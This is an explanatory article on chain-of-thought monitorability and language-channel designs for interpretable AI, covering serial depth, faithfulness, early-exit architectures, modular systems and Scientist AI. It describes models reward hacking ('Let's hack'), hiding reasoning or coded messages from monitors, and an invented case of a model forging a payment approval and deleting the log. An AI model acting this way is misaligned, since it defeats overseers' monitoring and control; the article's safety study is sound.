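# Can AI Systems Be Made Interpretable by Having Them Reason in Human Language?

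## What it means for an AI system to reason in a human-readable channel

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. One proposal for understanding them is to have them reason in ordinary language. A single model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or a system can consist of several parts that send one another messages in English. In both designs, an overseer would read this text to find out what the system is doing.

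Proponents hold that people can read a system built around human communication, at least well enough to catch serious misconduct. Critics reply that being readable would not make it safe. These claims are compatible, and quite a few researchers hold some version of both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the written reasoning of language models a "unique opportunity" for safety. It also warns that monitoring this reasoning can miss misbehaviour and create a false sense of security.

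### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer below. At the top of the stack, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins. Developers of the leading commercial models do not generally publish how many layers their models have, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog essay, puts the number at probably around 100.

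A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces each token. People run into a similar limit when they multiply 8,734 by 6,892 in their heads, an example from the essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*. They lose track of a partial product, and scratch paper solves the problem. A language model can use its own output as scratch paper. According to the same essay, anonymous 4chan posters noticed in late 2020 that OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve math problems it had previously failed if they told it to show its work. Researchers studied the trick and named it chain of thought, which now means the text a language model writes for itself while working on a problem, before it answers or acts.

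At first, users had to ask a model for a chain of thought. Reasoning models write one without being asked, because their developers train them by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to write at length before they answer or act. The first results that convinced OpenAI came in the middle of 2023, according to *An Alien Mind* by Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist.

The change in training affects what people can learn from reading a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model is merely prompted to reason, its chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a correct result and does not score the reasoning, so the chain can contain things the developer would penalise in a final answer, including an intention to misbehave.

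### Reading a finished network, or building a readable one

Most research on understanding neural networks is post hoc, meaning that it takes a trained network and tries to work out from the activations what the network is computing. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* compares this to cutting open a brain and reading the pulses of its neurons. The approach has produced insights but few practical techniques for supervising what a model does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's ..." (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), referring to large models that act over long periods in complicated environments.

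The alternative is to constrain the system beforehand so that some of the information that matters has to go through a language channel, a place in the system where information can pass onward only as text in a human language. If the text means what it appears to mean, nobody has to decode anything. The drawback is that the system has to work within this constraint.

This choice is older than reasoning models. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, coined the term "neuralese" for the vectors that artificial agents learned to send each other in cooperative games, such as one in which two simulated cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. They tried to translate the vectors after the fact by pairing each one with an English phrase that would lead a listener to the same belief about the situation. They noted that messaging protocols designed by hand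 are "in some sense, automatically interpretable", but complicate both training and use. The term has since come to describe reasoning inside a single model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses it for reasoning that a model does "in its head" in a form people cannot reliably follow. The more technical name is latent reasoning, which means many-step reasoning in a model's internal numbers, with nothing written down.

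### How far a model can reason without writing

Serial depth is the number of computing steps, each depending on the last, that a model can take before it must write something down. If a model with 100 layers has to answer immediately, it makes one forward pass, which can contain a chain of at most about 100 dependent steps, one per layer. Each layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but a step that needs that layer's result has to happen in a later layer.

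If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each token takes one pass through 100 layers, and each pass can build on the token before it. The longest path of dependent steps can therefore approach 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. But the path can get from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next only through a written token, which happens 999 times over the whole run. The model still has only about 100 steps between one token and the next.

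Passes are linked by attention as well as by tokens. Attention is a mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, that lets a later pass use activations from earlier ones. But it carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. What layer 60 computes for one token is available to layer 61 and above for the tokens that follow, but never to layer 1. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Unwritten reasoning can therefore span many tokens and draw on many stored activations, but it can't be more than about 100 steps long. The argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text depends on this limit.

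"Layer" is an imprecise unit, since different designs do different amounts of work in one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore borrows a measure from complexity theory. It represents the network's computation as a circuit of elementary operations on at most two numbers each. The depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest such circuit of reasonable size. Adding *n* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so a single layer contributes many steps. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most nine. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points where readable text appears. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662.

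Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety group Redwood Research, supply a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each vector and S the length of the text in tokens; the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 layers, vectors of 10,000 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000 elementary steps. Redwood allows more kinds of elementary operation than Google DeepMind, so their figures are not directly comparable. No open-source model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000 steps by Redwood's count.

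When a model reasons in ordinary text, the opaque depth of a whole working session equals that of one forward pass at full text length, so a longer chain adds only the slow growth of the S term. Sheffield and colleagues extend this bound to models that summarise their own notes, store them as text for later, or exchange written messages with other models. If the 100-layer model fed its final vector back into the bottom layer in place of a token, the whole path of nearly 100,000 layer-steps would contain no written text.

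A model's opaque serial depth depends on which text counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that writes by revising a draft over several rounds. It puts the model's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding conventional model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since enlarged or repurposed the code it is written in. They chose this definition because they wanted a figure that a developer can work out before training begins. Under it, a chain of thought that decays into gibberish during later training still counts as readable, so a low depth limits how much reasoning can go unwritten but doesn't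 guarantee that the writing makes sense.

### How much a token can carry

The text is also a low-bandwidth channel. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and less in normal prose, where some tokens are much more likely than others. A vector of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. Even the full chain of 1,000 tokens carries at most 16,600 bits, about a tenth of the vector's size.

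The figure of 160,000 bits measures storage, however, and reveals little about how much usable information is present. Many of the numbers may be redundant or noise, and later steps may need only a small part of the rest. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* gives a ratio of over 1000:1 for the same compression and concludes that much of the information is lost, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much of that loss matters. A person who writes down a partial product also leaves out nearly everything they were thinking, and still gets the multiplication right. Attention also gives the higher layers access to the earlier activations.

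To pass a result from its later layers back to its first, a model has to write it as a few discrete tokens. Text is attractive because the model learned those tokens from human writing, so people can usually read them. But the same step reduces a rich internal state to a fragment of a word, and each token takes time and money to generate, which tempts developers to get rid of text. Passing the vectors back directly might make models faster and more capable, and recurrent models partly do this by sending activations from a later layer back to an earlier one.

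### Legible, faithful, monitorable, safe

People who speak of "readable" AI can mean several different properties, and a system may have one without the others.

Text is legible if a competent human reader can follow its meaning. Not every chain of thought is legible. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes one from OpenAI's o3 model that includes the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

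A chain of thought is faithful if it states the factors that in fact determined the answer. Suppose, to take an invented case, that an employer has a model compare two job applicants, and it writes:

> Both candidates meet the requirements. The second has managed larger teams, and this post is mostly about managing people. I will recommend the second.

Every word of this is clear. The employer then swaps the two names, changes nothing else in the applications, and finds that the system still recommends the candidate with the same name. The name decided the recommendation, but the chain of thought does not mention it. The employer needed the experiment to discover this, because the text alone gave no reason to suspect it.

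A system is monitorable if an observer can identify its relevant conduct or intentions, here by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. A chain of thought can omit most of the computation and still reveal what the observer is looking for, while one written in private jargon could be entirely faithful but useless to the observer. Monitorability also depends on the kind of conduct being monitored, so the recruiting model above might be easy to monitor for theft and nearly impossible to monitor for bias.

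Safety is a further matter, because it concerns what the system does. Imagine a model with access to a company's payment system that writes:

> The transfer needs a second approval, and nobody will give one. This account can edit the approval log. I will enter the approval myself, send the money and delete the entry.

Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that it will make an unauthorized money transfer, and then makes it. The text is legible and faithful, and any attentive monitor would flag it, but the money is still lost unless a person or program reads the chain before the transfer goes out and has the authority to stop it. An innocent-looking chain also doesn't prove that the reasoning was harmless. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a task is easy enough for a model to do without writing, the malign part of the reasoning can stay in the activations while the text looks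 benign.

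## The case for making one model think in words

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed hiring authors to show language models how to write out their thoughts. Its Visible Thoughts Project offered $200,000 for the first pieces of a new training dataset and another $1 million to anyone who could produce the data at scale.

The data would be transcripts of a text adventure game, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. The writers would also record what the dungeon master was thinking before each passage. In MIRI's sample, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout on the way to breakfast. According to notes the player never sees, the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just found a zombie, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't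 know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

A full run would have 1,000 steps and about 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI guessed that it would need around 100 runs, or 20 years of an author's work. It planned to train a model both to write the next thought from the story so far and to write the next passage from the story and that thought. The thoughts had to help produce the story, so they could not be explanations added afterwards. To check this, the researchers would change a thought and see whether the story changed to match.

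Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, said he had little hope for safety plans that rely on AI systems having thoughts people can read, but he wanted evidence on whether anyone could build such systems. He noted that the project left open how the network would come up with the thoughts, which would remain a black box. GPT-3 might also be unable to learn from the data. If the project worked, it might make models more capable as well as more readable, which is why MIRI had first tried it in private. MIRI closed the project in May 2024, long after a simple prompt had become enough to get a model to write out its steps.

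Tamera Lanham started from such prompts in August 2022, when she proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", which meant forcing a language model to reason in writing and supervising that reasoning as well as the answer. This would require tests of whether the written reasoning was responsible for the answer, models that pass those tests, and automated tools that scan the reasoning for deception or power-seeking before the model acts. One of her ideas for building such a model was to give it fewer layers, so that it could do less computation internally and would have to write more. Another was to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's activations halfway through its reasoning, and then train the model to make this guess fail. If the answer isn't yet in the activations, the model presumably still needs the rest of the written reasoning to reach it.

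Lanham thought any of these steps might prove impossible. Her tests gave only qualitative evidence, and she considered them far from foolproof. She also worried that a model trained on human approval of its reasoning might learn to hide the parts people dislike, perhaps as coded messages in innocent-looking prose. A year later she published a follow-up on measuring whether written reasoning is faithful.

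### Why hard tasks should leave readable text

Korbak and colleagues supply a reason to expect that models will think out loud without anyone forcing them to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hard task takes many steps of reasoning, and the model needs a working memory to hold the intermediate results.
2. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought.
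3. Because the model learned to write from human text, it uses words in roughly the way people do.
4. So when a model solves a sufficiently hard task, people can read some of the reasoning it relied on.

They call this conclusion the externalized reasoning property.

The claim about transformers rests on the limit on serial depth, but the number of steps a person would take can be a misleading guide to which tasks run into that limit. Suppose each of 1,000 numbered boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers for 512 hops. A person would make the hops one at a time. A network could work out where two hops lead from every box at once, use the result to find where four hops lead, then eight, and get to 512 in nine rounds. In principle, a model with 100 layers has enough depth to do this without writing anything. A model has to write only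 if the task has no shortcut of this kind.

Complexity theorists have good reason to think that such tasks exist. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures imply that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions with partly random results. This helps the argument because overseers most want to read a model's plans. The theory describes how the required depth grows as problems get bigger, but it doesn't establish whether planning a particular cyberattack takes more steps than a particular model has.

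The limit on depth also can't make the text readable. A model could use the word "apple" to store a partial sum, and the chain of thought would still work equally well as memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models not to do this because of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human writing. To predict it well, the model has to use words with something like their human meanings, and they expect these meanings to carry over into the chain of thought. They are less confident of this as other incentives get stronger, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a chain for being useful whether or not a person could follow it. In their judgment, reinforcement learning has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but that may change if developers do much more of it.

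The conclusion covers only some of the reasoning, and the incriminating part may be short. A model planting a security flaw in a program might need hundreds of steps to design it, which would have to go through the text but could look like ordinary engineering. The decision to plant the flaw might take a single step, which would not have to be written out. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks a chain of thought could contain only the benign-looking reasoning.

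To argue that readable reasoning makes AI systems safe, they also have to assume that the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They think this is likely for misconduct that takes planning and has to escape notice, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to outside computers. They leave the general question open because some dangerous actions take little thought, and there will be more such actions as people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, a model authorized to approve large payments could misuse that authority without an elaborate plan.

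### What a model has to write, and what it tends to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where the model can't do the task without a chain of thought, from propensity, where it tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Necessity supports a stronger conclusion than propensity. If a model can't carry out an attack without writing down the plan, and people can still read what it writes, an overseer could reliably detect the worst misconduct, and a chain of thought with no sign of an attack would be real evidence that none is under way. If the model only tends to write down its plans, an overseer may notice misconduct that would otherwise have gone unseen, but a clean chain is only weak evidence, because the model could have done the same thing without writing about it. The tendency can also disappear if the model realises that someone is reading its chain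 of thought, or if its developer rewards shorter chains and it learns to skip steps.

Schulz (2025) builds on necessity in a proposal for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would first show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and then that monitoring can detect any that the chain adds. The first part is easier to test, since the developer can turn off the chain of thought and run its usual capability tests. The second part must hold even if the model tries to disguise its reasoning, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

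Korbak (2025), one of the paper's lead authors, makes a bolder case for necessity in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He claims that transformers must use a *legible* chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. This goes too far, because the architecture only forces the model to write something, and the paper says only that people can understand the text "by default". He also defines a sufficiently difficult task as one that the model can't complete without a chain of thought. That definition makes the "must" true of any model, so the dispute is about which tasks qualify.

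Korbak argues more convincingly that people overstate the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful, because researchers too often test models on tasks easy enough to do without writing. On such tasks, the chain can be written for show while contributing nothing to the answer. He cites work from Google DeepMind and the evaluation organisation METR suggesting that chains become more faithful as tasks get harder, as one would expect if the necessity argument is right. As evidence for propensity, he notes that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when told to.

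It's hard to tell how much of the readability people see today comes from habit and how much from necessity. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how often, in cases like this, the model needed to write anything. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because a change in training could end a habit, while the need to write should last as long as the tasks remain too hard to do without it.

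The need to reason in words won't last forever either, because it will apply to fewer tasks as models become able to do more reasoning in their activations. Still, measurements of serial depth are fairly reassuring about standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years, and they expect this to continue if developers only make the models bigger. Some changes may even reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic calculator on a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. They got a depth of 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for a conventional Gemma model that uses about as many parameters per token.

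However, depth is only a proxy for how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, and a shallow network can still learn to do more in each pass. A new architecture could also suddenly increase how much a model can do this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a chain of thought that is substantially harder to monitor than those of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but think Astra may have two or three times the depth of its predecessors.

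Korbak and colleagues concede two further limits. More advanced models that understand their situation may avoid thinking out loud, and may deliberately obscure any reasoning they have to write. A firm commitment to leave chains of thought alone could also rule out something better. They find it plausible, though far from clear, that training models to reason in approved ways would make them much safer, even if their chains of thought became less revealing. For these reasons, they want to use monitoring alongside other safety methods.

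### Notes made before the answer

When asked why it gave an answer, an ordinary chatbot will usually produce a sensible explanation. It writes that explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. If the chatbot is asked to reason first, its reasoning can help produce the answer, but the same pressure to please shapes both.

A reasoning model's notes are under much less of that pressure if the developer rewards only the result. Training then changes the chain of thought only through its effect on the final answer, which is also how training changes the activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the chain as part of the model's working state that happens to be in English. Suppose a model has to repair a program and could pass the test by recognising the test's inputs and returning the expected results. It might lose the reward if it stated this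 plan in its final answer, but writing the plan in the chain of thought brings no penalty and may help the model carry it out.

This is a good reason to prefer the notes to a requested explanation, but only if the developer leaves the notes alone. If the developer starts to reward notes that look responsible, the model will be trained to write them for a reader too. Even if the developer rewards only answers that look nice, this may change the notes, because the same network usually writes both.

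The proposal is for an automated monitor, often a weaker language model, to read the chain of thought along with other information about the task and flag anything suspicious. Other software can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review.

### Stopping early to write more

Lanham suggested using shallower models, but shallow models are usually weak. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a post from a research mentorship programme, argues that training a small model to write out everything would take far more computing power than training a larger model to the same ability. Some work, such as recalling a fact, also takes much less computation inside the network than in writing. The post therefore proposes keeping all the layers and training the model to use them only when necessary.

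An ordinary transformer runs every token through all its layers, even when the next word is obvious. It can use the spare layers to prepare for later words, and this preparation doesn't appear in the text. If the model stopped computing as soon as it had settled on the next token, it would have less room for hidden preparation and might have to write down its intermediate steps.

To make this possible, the researchers add a small exit unit at every fifth layer. Each unit computes a probability of stopping, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether to stop. If it stops, the model freezes its current vector and uses it to choose the token. Otherwise the vector continues to the next layer.

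Training has two stages. In the first, the altered model learns to imitate the original one while stopping where this makes little difference. The researchers read off a prediction for the next token at each layer *k* and measure how far it is from the final layer's prediction. They use the KL divergence, written *D*ₖ below, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The target probability of stopping on reaching layer *k* is

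*s*ₖ = 2 × (1 − σ(*F* × *D*ₖ))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To get the overall chance of stopping at layer *k*, they multiply *s*ₖ by the chance that the model has not already stopped lower down.

*F* is the adjustable setting, which the researchers call the KL factor. If a layer's prediction matches the final layer's exactly, *s*ₖ is 1 whatever the value of *F*. If the divergence is 0.5, the model should stop about 94% of the time when *F* is 0.25, but only about 24% of the time when *F* is 4. A low setting therefore makes the model stop on rough guesses. After training, a user can also raise or lower the stopping probabilities directly, for example to make early exits more likely in high-stakes work.

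In the second stage, reinforcement learning would reward correct answers and penalize the model for using more layers on average and for drifting too far from the original model. The developer would choose the size of the layer penalty. This stage is supposed to push the model to move its reasoning into text, but the researchers were still developing it when they published their first results.

Those results come from the first stage, which used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The researchers gave each version the same 50 school-level maths problems and had GPT-5 score the output's coherence from 1 to 10.

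| KL factor | Coherence | Tokens that stopped early | Average layers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| 2.0 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0.0% |

The model learned to stop at different layers for different tokens, in close agreement with its targets, but the savings were small. At a KL factor of 1.0, the researchers' standard setting, nearly half the tokens stopped early, mostly between layers 20 and 25. The model skipped fewer than two of its 28 layers per token on average, and the version that skipped substantially more produced nonsense.

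The design also doesn't reduce the maximum opaque serial depth, because some tokens still go through the whole stack. A model could use full passes for the tokens where it conceals its reasoning. The penalty in the second stage would discourage this during training but wouldn't rule it out.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests that developers might adopt early exits anyway to save computing power. Whether early exits save any depends on how much longer the chains of thought become. If a model skips 6.4% of its layers per token, a chain about 7% longer cancels the saving, and the design is meant to make chains longer.

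None of these experiments tested whether early stopping moves reasoning into the text. The first stage trains the model to reproduce the original model's writing, so there is little reason to expect extra reasoning in its text. The researchers acknowledge that a model under pressure to stop early might write filler that looks like reasoning to gain more forward passes for computation. They plan to replace parts of the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, and to measure whether monitors catch more misconduct. They also don't know whether the method works on larger models or on kinds of tasks that the training did not cover.

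## The case for building systems from parts that talk to each other in language

Early exits keep all the reasoning inside one model but encourage it to write more of that reasoning down. A more ambitious proposal is to divide the work among several modules that can exchange only text. A module is a part of the system that runs separately, starting from the text it receives, and its activations never reach another module. In most of these designs, each module is a language model.

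When one model writes a chain of thought, attention still carries some information forward without words. Two modules have no such route between them, so one can use a result the other has worked out only if it received that result in a message. The system can keep a copy of every message.

### One question, five modules

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a doctor has a 40-page report on a clinical trial and wants to know whether it shows that a new drug lowers blood pressure. One model could read the whole report and answer. A modular system might do it this way:

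1. A coordinator gets the doctor's question and the table of contents. It writes three sub-questions and picks a section of the report for each.
2. The methods module gets the section on how the trial worked and the question of what the control group took. It answers: "A tablet with no active ingredient. A random list decided who got which tablet."
3. The results module gets one table and the question of how far blood pressure fell. It answers: "By 12 points with the drug and 5 points in the control group."
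4. The dropout module gets the section on patients who left. It answers: "31 of the 120 patients on the drug and 6 of the 120 in the control group."
5. The final module gets the doctor's question and the three answers, but no part of the report. It writes: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 7 points more than a dummy tablet. About a quarter of the patients on the drug dropped out, so the result may not hold for people who tolerate it badly."

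A reader can check whether the coordinator sent the right questions, compare each answer with one short section, and judge whether the conclusion follows from the answers. The reader can also rerun a single module with a different input. For example, changing the 12 to a 5 would mean the drug did no better than the dummy tablet, so the final module should change its conclusion. If it still recommends the drug, the conclusion didn't come from the answers.

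The messages don't show how each module gets from its input to its answer. The results module might read the wrong row of the table and give an answer that looks just as confident. The final module might favour the drug because of articles in its training data, without any message mentioning them. If all five modules are copies of one model, they also share whatever that model learned in training, so they can favour the same conclusion without communicating.

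A designer can limit how much information passes between modules by capping message length. At 16.6 bits per token, a 200-token message carries at most about 3,300 bits, roughly a fiftieth of the space that one token's vector can take up inside a large model. But that is still more than 400 bytes, enough for a password or a short instruction, and a module can send many messages. The cap also doesn't ensure that people understand what the messages mean.

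Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools with language models, worked on this approach under the name factored cognition. It wanted reasoning to be "authentic", meaning that people can read it, it leaves nothing out, and it actually produces the conclusion. Splitting up the work helps with the last two, because the final module doesn't have the trial report and so can't rely on a passage that the other modules left out of their answers. Ought's tools recorded each step, so a user who asked whether a paper used a placebo could open any step and see its input and output.

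Ought also avoided training the whole process on its final result. Such training would reward any message that helps the next module, whether or not a person would understand it. Ought hoped to perform as well as systems trained end to end, and expected that dividing the work among modules would help with tasks too complex to handle by lengthening a single chain of thought.

### Writing down plans and memories

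A system that acts in the world also has goals, plans and memories, and the designer has to decide which to keep in text.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes that AI systems put their plans in text. He contrasts a single agent, whose goals and plans may be internal and effectively secret, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to several models, which write competing plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and agents with narrow tasks carry out the chosen one in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Separate monitors follow the results and help revise the plan.

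The agents have to be able to interpret a plan to carry it out, and Drexler thinks people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". He suggests rejecting plans that come with a poor explanation. The design is meant for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning, execution and auditing. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game.

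Overseers of an open agency can see the plans and the criticism of them, but not how a planner came up with its plans or why it offered these and not others. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketches a related design. In March 2024 he added that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had made most of the draft outdated, though he still considers that programme an open agency architecture.

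The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on written memory as well as written plans in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their language agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5. Each resident's program recorded nearby events as sentences, had the model score them for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day campaigning, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

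Such an agent is a series of modules that run one after another. The language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any long-term plan has to be written in the file, where an overseer can read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model itself stays unreadable. They compare it to the human brain, because people can explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires without understanding neurons.

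The two philosophers think this matters a great deal for safety. They start from an earlier estimate that AGI, if anyone develops it, has about a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. To show how much language agents might help, they divide two of the probabilities behind that figure by ten and halve a third, which reduces the total to about 0.05%. With milder reductions, they get 1.9%. They offer these numbers only as illustrations, and the numbers aren't separate evidence, because they follow from how much the two already trust the architecture.

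### Making the procedure readable

Even a complete record of messages may not show why the system called a particular module or what it would have done if the module's answer had been different. Conjecture, a London startup, therefore wanted to make the procedure itself readable. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes AI that solves problems the way people do. A chess program, for instance, would play well for the reasons a strong human player does.

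Conjecture calls any computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic". It proposes using as little Magic as possible and keeping track of where it is. It compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must use the keyword "unsafe" to mark code that gives up the usual guarantees about memory. As a test, it also proposes that these systems should be able to replace the people in any safety scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

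Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that would use large language models sparingly, alongside ordinary software, small models trained for particular tasks and a person who can step in. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024) describes what the startup had built by then. Its Tactics platform lets a developer send a request to a language model in one line of code. The company was also working on CTAC, a programming language for writing procedures that call such models. It wanted a feature that would check the recent record of a run and pause the program until a person had looked at it. Conjecture called CTAC an early proof of concept.

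The roadmap also shows how a system made of readable parts can become hard to oversee. Its example is Voyager, which uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, or skills, that later programs can reuse. Some skills have sensible names such as "craftChest.js", but the same run also produced "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js" and "catchFiveFishSafely.js". A programmer could read any one of these files, but a library of thousands of overlapping files would be hard to understand as a whole. Conjecture considers this the central problem of adding more skills and suggests better debugging tools and measures of complexity to address it.

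Even a readable procedure may call models whose contents are unknown. Conjecture therefore imagined "empty" language models, which would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model had concluded from each. In the clinical trial example, they could make sure that the final module had never learned anything about the drug. But Conjecture said that it couldn't afford to develop a truly empty model, and worked on teaching facts to existing models instead.

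A proposal for inherently interpretable architectures goes further. Its proponents want people to be able to read the basic computation itself, for example as a graph in which each module has a specific function. They don't want to rely on a model's written account of its reasoning, which might be misleading. An attempt to deceive would also have to appear in the graph. They would start with a small system they fully understand, predict what it will learn and how quickly, and enlarge it only if the predictions hold.

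This approach leaves less of the computation hidden than any system that uses a language model as a module. But its proponents admit that people may not be able to read the computation without translating at least some of it. They also doubt that human language is flexible or precise enough for high performance, so they look to graphs and other symbols.

### Writing hypotheses as sentences

*Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides it into a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The theories consist of statements in natural or formal language.

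The design is meant to make the model estimate what is true, whereas a standard language model predicts what a person is likely to say. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, the model learns only that somebody wrote it. It has to infer whether the sentence is true, treating truth as one of several hidden causes that could explain why someone wrote it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. Its Predictor can answer a question directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how likely the answer would be if the statement were true, then averages over the possibilities.

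Suppose that someone asks whether a shipment will arrive late, and the Explainer proposes the statement "A storm will close the port." The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It thinks a delay has a probability of 0.9 if the port closes and 0.1 if it doesn't. The overall probability of a delay is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the Predictor gives 0.15 when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent, and training penalises the difference. A reader can see the statement about the storm, disagree with the 0.3 and work out how much a different figure would change the answer.

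These numbers are used to calculate the answer, so the explanation partly determines it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale which looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion will violate the rules of probability and be penalized. That would catch a bad inference, but a consistent set of wrong numbers could still escape the penalty. For example, if the Predictor puts the chance of a storm at 0.02, the average comes to about 0.12, which is consistent with a direct answer of 0.12. To rule this out, they need the further argument that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which their training method doesn't directly encourage. They also concede that the model may have beliefs it can't express in words, which would never appear in the Explainer's output.

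All of this is still theory. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for turning raw sources into suitable statements, but they don't provide an algorithm for doing so. Developers also can't assume that existing language models have the required consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a paper about testing frontier models for it, cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one.

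### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

Suppose a dishonest employee uses a company's modular system to commit invoice fraud. One module looks up who approves payments. Another writes a letter explaining that a supplier has changed banks. A third registers a web address for an office supply business. Each request looks routine, and a monitor that reads one module's messages at a time would probably approve all three, even though together they provide most of what the employee needs for the fraud.

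Splitting up the work makes this fraud harder to catch. A single model doing the whole job would have had all the pieces and might have recognised the scheme, refused to help or mentioned it in its chain of thought. Ought's method withholds the larger context from each module so that the module has to rely on what it receives, but this also prevents the module from recognising that it is contributing to a crime.

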